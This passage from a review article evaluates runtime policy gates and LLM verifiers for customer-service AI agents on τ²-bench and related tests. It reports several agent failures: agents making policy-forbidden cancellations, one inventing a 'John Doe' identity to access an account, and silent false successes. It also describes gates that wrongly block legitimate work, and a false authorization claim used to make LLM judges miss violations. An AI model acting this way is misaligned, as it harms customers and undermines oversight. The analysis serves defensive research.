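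The company can restore the promise through stricter calibration, lowering the permitted miss rate per step from δ/H to δ/H − η̄(ρ). This works only if η̄(ρ) is below δ/H. In the example, δ/H is 0.25%, so someone would have to verify that every permitted change to the text raises the miss rate by less than 0.25 percentage points. If the verified limit were 0.15 points, the permitted miss rate would drop to 0.1% per step. By the calibration formula, the company would then need at least 999 examples of violations instead of 399, and the gate would refuse more legitimate work.

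The experiment suggests that such small margins are unrealistic for current judges. Ray added a short false claim of authorization to the text the judges read, without changing the item being judged, and most of the judges then missed substantially more violations. Ray tested only one alteration at one threshold, and a determined attacker would try many. Such experiments can show that a judge is vulnerable, but they can't provide the verified upper limit that the stricter calibration needs.

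If an attacker can make violations look like ordinary operations, a judge can catch every violation only by blocking the ordinary operations too. The better defence is to keep the attacker's text away from the judge. For example, a judge that decides whether a payment fits the user's request could receive the request, the amount and the recipient's record, but not the document the agent was reading. The news firm can't do this, because the text it needs to judge is the text the attacker has influenced.

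### Who should write the threat model?

The customer table shows why it is hard to get invariants that experts can readily state and that also account for an attacker. A data engineer who says "for every customer" means all the company's customers, and she has no reason to spell that out. Taken literally, the phrase leaves out any customer with no rows, which an attacker can exploit. Experts learn what normal work looks like, so they naturally don't mention things no colleague would do.

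The NOMOS results don't show that a domain expert can overcome this. AgentDojo comes without policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote them, and they acknowledge that several clauses for the chat, travel and office tasks name the attackers' specific targets. Their evidence is better for banking, where three general rules covered all nine attack goals. But they were studying prompt injection, and a bank's payments manager might not have thought to restrict recipients to people the user had named or paid.

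It seems better to divide the work. A security engineer can write the threat model, because it concerns permissions, software and possible attacks. Much of it can be looked up, since a database keeps a list of which accounts may write to which tables. The engineer can then go through each rule and check who can change the data behind every term. This would show, for example, that the agent can write to the customer table. The expert still has to decide what to do about it, because only she knows whether a customer's history may ever be removed, and under what procedure.

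They can also rely less on foresight by listing the permitted changes instead of the forbidden ones. The transition rules for the customer table do this for existing rows, which may only stay the same or close. If the expert forgets to permit a legitimate change, such as a spelling correction, the gate refuses it and someone complains, whereas a harmful change missing from a list of forbidden ones gets through, possibly with no complaint until the data is gone. *Agenra* notes that a separate check of whether the task came out as intended may reveal such a missing requirement.

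## What happened when gates were tested on agents

A gate can enforce every rule correctly and still be of little use if the agent gives up after each refusal, so tests have to measure both what the gate blocked and whether the customer got what she was entitled to. Most of the evidence comes from τ²-bench, the test environment with simulated customers.

### How τ²-bench scores an agent

In τ²-bench, a language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to cancel a flight or return an order. The agent talks to this customer and uses tools to read and write a small database. Its prompt contains the company's policy. There are 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks, and in many of them the agent should refuse the request. When the conversation ends, software compares the database with the state a correct session would have produced.

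*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes a typical failure. A customer asks an airline's AI agent to cancel a reservation, and the agent does so although the policy forbids it. The conversation ends politely, but the session fails because the database has changed. A language model that reads the transcript would probably miss this. Im had two people label 120 sessions, and they found a forbidden change in 11. A small judge model wrongly passed all 11, and a much stronger one, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 6 of them. When GPT-5.6 Sol was also given the policy, it caught all 11 but wrongly failed 40 of the 55 sessions that were entirely correct.

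Besides false refusals, the studies below use four measures:

- The violation rate is the share of state-changing calls (calls that write to the database) that break the policy.
- Task success is the share of sessions that end with the right database.
- Success in every one of k trials, written pass^k, measures consistency. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials at a task, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. An agent that succeeds in three of five trials scores 60% for k = 1, 30% for k = 2 and 0% for k = 5.
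- Safe completion is the share of sessions that end with the right database and contain no violation along the way.

Task success and safe completion can differ a lot. For example, an agent that changes an order without asking the customer to confirm may still leave the database correct.

### Fewer violations, and fewer changes

Yu and colleagues tested the rules that NOMOS compiled from the benchmark's policies. The gemma-4-26B model played both the agent and the customer, with five trials of each airline task and four of each retail task. To avoid judging the gate by its own rules, they counted violations with a separate, hand-written set.

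| Measure | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations among state-changing calls | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |
| State-changing calls per session | 1.41 | 0.46 | 1.34 | 1.28 |
| Task success | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Success in every trial | 20.0% | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.8% |
| Safe completion | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

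The airline agent made only a third as many changes with the gate as without it, but nearly all of the lost changes were violations. Compliant changes fell slightly, from 119 to 113, so the violation rate didn't fall simply because the agent did less. In retail, compliant changes rose from 423 to 542. Most retail refusals (84%) were for a missing confirmation, so the agent probably asked the customer to confirm and tried again.

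The gain in airline task success is uncertain for a single trial, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to +18.0 points. The gain is statistically significant when success requires passing two, three or four trials, but not when it requires passing all five. Retail success didn't change significantly. The most common retail violation, acting without confirmation, usually leaves the database correct, so preventing it doesn't improve the score.

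Safe completion does count such violations, and it rose in both domains. In retail, it rose 6.8 points under the strict reading of the confirmation clause, but only 0.7 points if one "yes" can cover a batch of changes, and that smaller gain could easily be chance. The airline gain is significant under both readings.

The violation rates also depend on the hand-written rules used to detect violations. Yu and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, review 160 calls, and it agreed with the rules only about half the time. They checked 77 disagreements against the session records. The model was wrong in 30, 43 depended on how the confirmation clause was interpreted, and in 3 the rules had missed a real violation. After they added two rules to cover those missed cases, the violation rate for retail sessions with the gate rose from 3.3% to 6.9%, because the compiled gate didn't enforce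 those clauses either. Violations of clauses missing from both the hand-written rules and the gate would still go uncounted.

Judged by the same hand-written rules, false refusals were rare. In a replay of the ungated sessions, the compiled rules refused 228 airline calls and 159 retail calls. The hand-written rules also refused all 228 of those airline calls and 153 of the retail calls. This comparison probably makes the gate look better than it is, because both sets of rules wrongly block cabin upgrades for basic economy passengers.

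Yu and colleagues repeated the airline test with Llama 3.3 70B as both agent and customer. With the gate, task success rose from 22.8% to 46.8%, and violations fell from 359 of 413 changes to 2 of 28. Here the agent did less, since compliant changes also fell, from 54 to 26. The gated agent succeeded in 117 of 250 sessions but made only 28 changes, so at least 89 of the successes involved no change. A gate that blocked every change would have left the database in the same state in those 89 sessions, and so would have scored about 36% or more, well above the score without a gate. A large gain on the airline tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent can get useful work done behind a gate.

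### Four gates written by hand

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) found a similar gain with four short Python checks. The checks tested whether a reservation was eligible for cancellation, whether a baggage change was allowed, whether the number of passengers stayed the same, and whether the agent had read a record before changing it.

Reddy and colleagues attribute the gain to how the airline's tools work. The cancellation tool checks that a reservation exists and then cancels it, even when the fare rules forbid it. The agent gets no error and may report success. Of the failures they observed without gates, 78% were silent in this way.

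With GPT-4o mini, an older and cheaper model, success rose from 74 of 250 sessions (29.6%) to 105 of 250 (42.0%). The share of tasks in which the agent succeeded in all five trials rose from 8.0% to 26.0%. Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a gate refused at least one call, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks, the change was small enough to be due to chance. When Reddy and colleagues repeated the experiment with new random seeds and 15 trials per task, success rose from 30.8% to 43.1%.

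The gates varied widely in how often their refusals were correct. Reddy and colleagues counted a refusal as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided the refused call. Besides the four gates in the main test, they checked a fifth, for basic economy fares.

| Gate | Calls refused | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 (100%) |
| Read before writing | 90 | 70 (78%) |
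| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 (83%) |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 (100%) |

The cancellation gate was the only one whose removal lowered task success. The baggage gate made 42 blocks, and 40 of them stopped legitimate work. The overall result did not show this, so a company that looked only at task success would have kept the gate.

In one task, the customer gives the agent false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. With the gates, the agents handled this correctly in 16 of 16 trials, compared with at most 1 of 16 without them. The cancellation gate reads the facts from the reservation, so the customer's false claims don't affect the result.

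A stronger model, GPT-5.2, also improved with the gates, from 61.2% to 71.6%. Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat this run, and the 95% interval for the gain starts at only 0.4 points. Three tasks in which the gates intervened got worse, so rules that help one model can apparently hinder another.

### Why the airline gains don't carry over to retail

The retail tools already enforce many of the shop's rules. For example, if an agent tries to cancel an order that has already shipped, the tool returns an error and changes nothing. Reddy and colleagues tested gates on eight retail tasks, and successful trials fell from 40 of 64 to 37 of 64. The difference could be chance, but they attribute most of it to a bug in their gate that blocked corrected calls the tool would have accepted.

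He and colleagues found the same split when they compared their own system with AgentSpec, the rule language with triggers and checks. They tested four agent models, with one attempt per task. In the airline domain, AgentSpec raised safe completion for three of the four models, including from 34% to 50% for GPT-5.4 mini. In retail, it lowered safe completion for all four by 1 to 9 points. Most of these differences are small, but they fit the explanation that a gate improves task success mainly where the tools let harmful calls through.

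The choice of tasks within a domain also affects the measured gain. FORGE, which compiles policies into Datalog, has the most impressive figures. Yu and colleagues report that it raised the number of successful trials from 52 to 88 out of 90 (58% to 98%), but those trials covered only six selected airline and retail tasks. Reddy and colleagues found a gain of 12.4 points across all 50 tasks, and 30.0 points when they looked only at eight tasks rich in the errors their gates catch. FORGE may well work better than the other gates, but we can't tell by how much from six selected tasks.

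### The verifier tax

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, seem to have found the opposite. Their checks stopped up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely in most settings. Dantas and colleagues consider this the most important finding from any single study they reviewed, and take it as evidence that blocking unsafe actions isn't enough.

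Sah and colleagues ran the experiment on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, using two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. Across 2,970 sessions, they compared an agent that acted directly with two versions that had a planner and a verifier. The verifier was the same language model with a different prompt, not a compiled check. One version gave the verifier only general principles, and the other also gave it the policy rules. If the verifier rejected three proposals in a row, the software ran the last one anyway.

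Safe completion was as follows.

| Agent and tasks | No verifier | Verifier without the policy | Verifier with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 4.4% | 2.9% |

Safe completion was already close to zero without a verifier, so the verifier can't have caused the low figures, but it didn't raise them much either. The "tax" in the title refers to the longer conversations and extra computing that verification requires.

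The 94% figure, which comes from GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks, is also hard to reconcile with the other results. If the verifier had stopped nearly every violation, few successful sessions should have contained one, but nearly all did. The rule that let a proposal through after three rejections can't explain this, because it applied in only 28 sessions. The most likely explanation is that the verifier and the program that audited the sessions afterwards applied different standards.

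Most of the retail violations the audit found were made-up identifiers. In one session without a verifier, a customer hesitated to share her details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted this and gave the agent access to an account, and the benchmark scored the session as a success. Sah and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard for a verifier that only reads text to determine where an identifier came from. They propose a program that checks every identifier against earlier tool results, but they didn't test one. Such a check would also have to accept details the customer typed. A rule that only required a successful lookup would have accepted the John Doe details.

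The agents rarely succeeded after a rejection, but their success rate was low even without one. With GPT-OSS-20B, at most about a fifth of the airline sessions with a rejection ended in success. Across all the sessions with a verifier, 18.7% succeeded when the verifier rejected something and no tool returned an error, compared with 21.3% when neither happened. Success fell to 7.7% in sessions with both a rejection and a tool error, though those tasks may have been harder.

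### A gate that couldn't see the order status

Im tested gates on τ²-bench in 2,160 sessions, using 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks, with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini as agents. Without gates, the agents made a change when they should have made none in 58 of 300 airline sessions (19.3%) but only 2 of 240 retail sessions (0.8%), so gates had almost nothing to prevent in retail.

Here too, the gate was a language model (GPT-4.1 mini) that decided whether the evidence supported each proposed change. Im tried three versions. One only recorded its objections, another let the agent revise its proposal up to twice and then allowed the change even if it still failed, and the strictest ended the session if the revised proposal still failed.

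Even the strictest version had no statistically significant effect. With GPT-4.1 mini in the airline domain, only the session without the gate had a forbidden change in 11 matched pairs, and only the session with it had one in 4 (p = 0.12). With GPT-4.1 in retail, the gate seemed to do harm. Only the agent without the gate was right about whether to make a change in 17 pairs, and only the agent with it was right in 4. This difference also wasn't significant after correction for the eight comparisons Im made. With three trials per task, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

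Im then traced two retail sessions and found a defect. To save space, the gate read only the first 800 characters of each message. In one session, a customer asked for a legitimate change to a pending order, but the order's status appeared at character 950 of the tool's result, which the gate didn't read. The gate refused the change five times, mostly because nothing confirmed that the order was pending, and then ended the session. In the other session, the gate's summary left out the messages in which the customer had proved her identity, and the gate kept refusing until the agent gave up.

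Retail results exceeded 800 characters 59.4% of the time, compared with 27.5% for airline results, which could explain why retail did worse. Im didn't measure how much of the difference the defect caused, or rerun the test with the defect fixed. A compiled check would have avoided this mistake by reading the status field directly. But a programmer could make an equivalent mistake by writing a compiled check that reads the wrong field, and the agent would be just as unable to correct it.

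### What the agent can do after a refusal

What the agent could do after a gate blocked an action explains some of the disagreement between these studies. If a gate blocks a change because the customer hasn't confirmed it, the agent can ask for confirmation. If the gate blocks a forbidden cancellation, the agent can tell the customer no, which τ²-bench counts as success. Im's agent had no such option because it couldn't move the order status into the part of the message that the gate read.

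A permitted route doesn't help if the agent can't find it. In one airline task, Reddy and colleagues saw GPT-4o mini repeatedly run into the same refusal and fail all five trials. Sah and colleagues found similar loops, in which the verifier returned the same reason three times and the agent didn't change its approach. They conclude that allowing more attempts would make almost no difference.

The wording of the refusal probably matters as well. When NOMOS refuses an action, it returns the rule and the policy sentence behind it. In one of Sah and colleagues' sessions, the verifier rejected a flight change with a message that the agent first had to verify the customer's identity by passport or by email and postcode. The agent apologised, asked for those details and completed the task safely. A bare "not permitted" would not have told it what was missing. Reddy and colleagues point out that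 their gates also return a reason, so some of their gain may come from the explanation rather than from the block. They didn't compare the same gates with and without the explanation.

SOTERIA does the most to help the agent recover, because it lets the agent return to its plan after a refusal. He et al. tested the system on the airline tasks, adding its parts one at a time. Each cell below gives the share of tasks completed, followed by the share completed without a violation.

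| Configuration | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 54%, 44% | 58%, 32% |
| Plan checked by a verifier | 56%, 46% | 56%, 32% |
| With ready-made sub-plans | 54%, 50% | 62%, 38% |
| With the runtime monitor | 60%, 60% | 62%, 62% |

The monitor made the largest difference. With Gemini, it didn't change the number of completed tasks, but every completion was now free of violations. The agents could evidently do these tasks within the rules, but often broke the rules until the monitor stopped them. He and colleagues didn't test the monitor without a plan, so the experiment can't show how much the plan helped the agents recover.

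They report no violations across 207 tasks and four models. The monitor blocks any call that would break the same specification that defines a violation, so this result mainly confirms that the monitor works. They also corrected and added rules while auditing the results. Yu and colleagues' separate hand-written rules are a harder test.

SOTERIA's gains in safe completion are more informative. With Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest agent in the test, safe completion on the retail tasks rose from 46.5% to 90.4%. On Toolathlon, a set of long tasks with files and documents, the same model without safeguards completed 30.2% of tasks, but only 11.6% without a violation. With SOTERIA it completed 18.6%, all without violations. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad the violations are. One Toolathlon rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, and a user might prefer a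 document the agent hasn't reread to no document at all.

### Running costs

A compiled check takes almost no time to run. NOMOS took 3 microseconds per decision on average over 1,801 replayed calls. Airline sessions lasted 21.3 seconds with the gate and 20.1 seconds without it.

For comparison, Yu and colleagues built their own version of PolicyGuard, in which a language model reads the conversation before every state-changing call. It made 347 model calls over 250 sessions and raised the average session time to 37.1 seconds. Task success was 47.2%, about the same as the compiled gate's 47.6%. When they replaced the verifier with a model they could run on their own machines, success in all five trials dropped to 16.0%, half the compiled gate's 32.0%. A company that wants to keep customer data in-house may therefore have to accept a worse verifier.

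Sah and colleagues' agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens with a planner and verifier as without them. SOTERIA's monitor adds little cost, but its planner adds more because it writes a new plan after every customer message. With GPT-5.4 mini, SOTERIA raised the cost of an airline task from 3.1 cents to 12.5. On Toolathlon, where one plan is enough for the whole task, it cut the cost with Claude Opus 4.6 from 97 cents to 43 because the agent wasted fewer steps.

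Compiled rules also take money and time to prepare. NOMOS made 40 model calls to compile the airline policy, which cost $1.02 with a commercial model. He and colleagues spent a few hours on each benchmark, mostly reading the policy and checking the generated rules. These figures exclude the time of the people who take over when an agent gives up after a refusal, which could easily cost a company more than the computing.

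### What the tests leave out

The rules in these experiments came from researchers or language models that worked from a finished policy document. No airline employee or shop manager had to state the rules, so the results don't show how a gate would perform when enforcing an expert's own account of her field. Reddy and colleagues also wrote and tested their gates on the same set of tasks, and they acknowledge that new tasks would be a fairer test. A better experiment would freeze a set of rules written by experts, then run agents on tasks that neither the experts nor the programmers had seen.

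The sessions were also short. Each covered one customer's request, and Sah and colleagues stopped theirs after 15 or 30 turns. A warehouse agent would work on the same tables for months while old errors built up and the company changed its policy, and a test of single conversations can't measure those effects.

Replication has been limited too. Reddy and colleagues repeated their own experiment with new seeds but the same tasks and gates. Yu and colleagues changed the agent model but not the rules. He and colleagues came closer to an outside test by running AgentSpec, but they ran it as a competitor to their own system.

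Much of the evidence also comes from the same 50 airline tasks, so several favourable results there are weaker evidence than results from separate domains would be. Reddy and colleagues looked for another benchmark with permissive tools, rules that a program can check, and tasks that give the agent a reason to break those rules, but didn't find one. They tested five gates on the closest match, a simulated office called WorkBench. Only one gate ever blocked a call, because the tasks rarely gave the agent a reason to break a rule.
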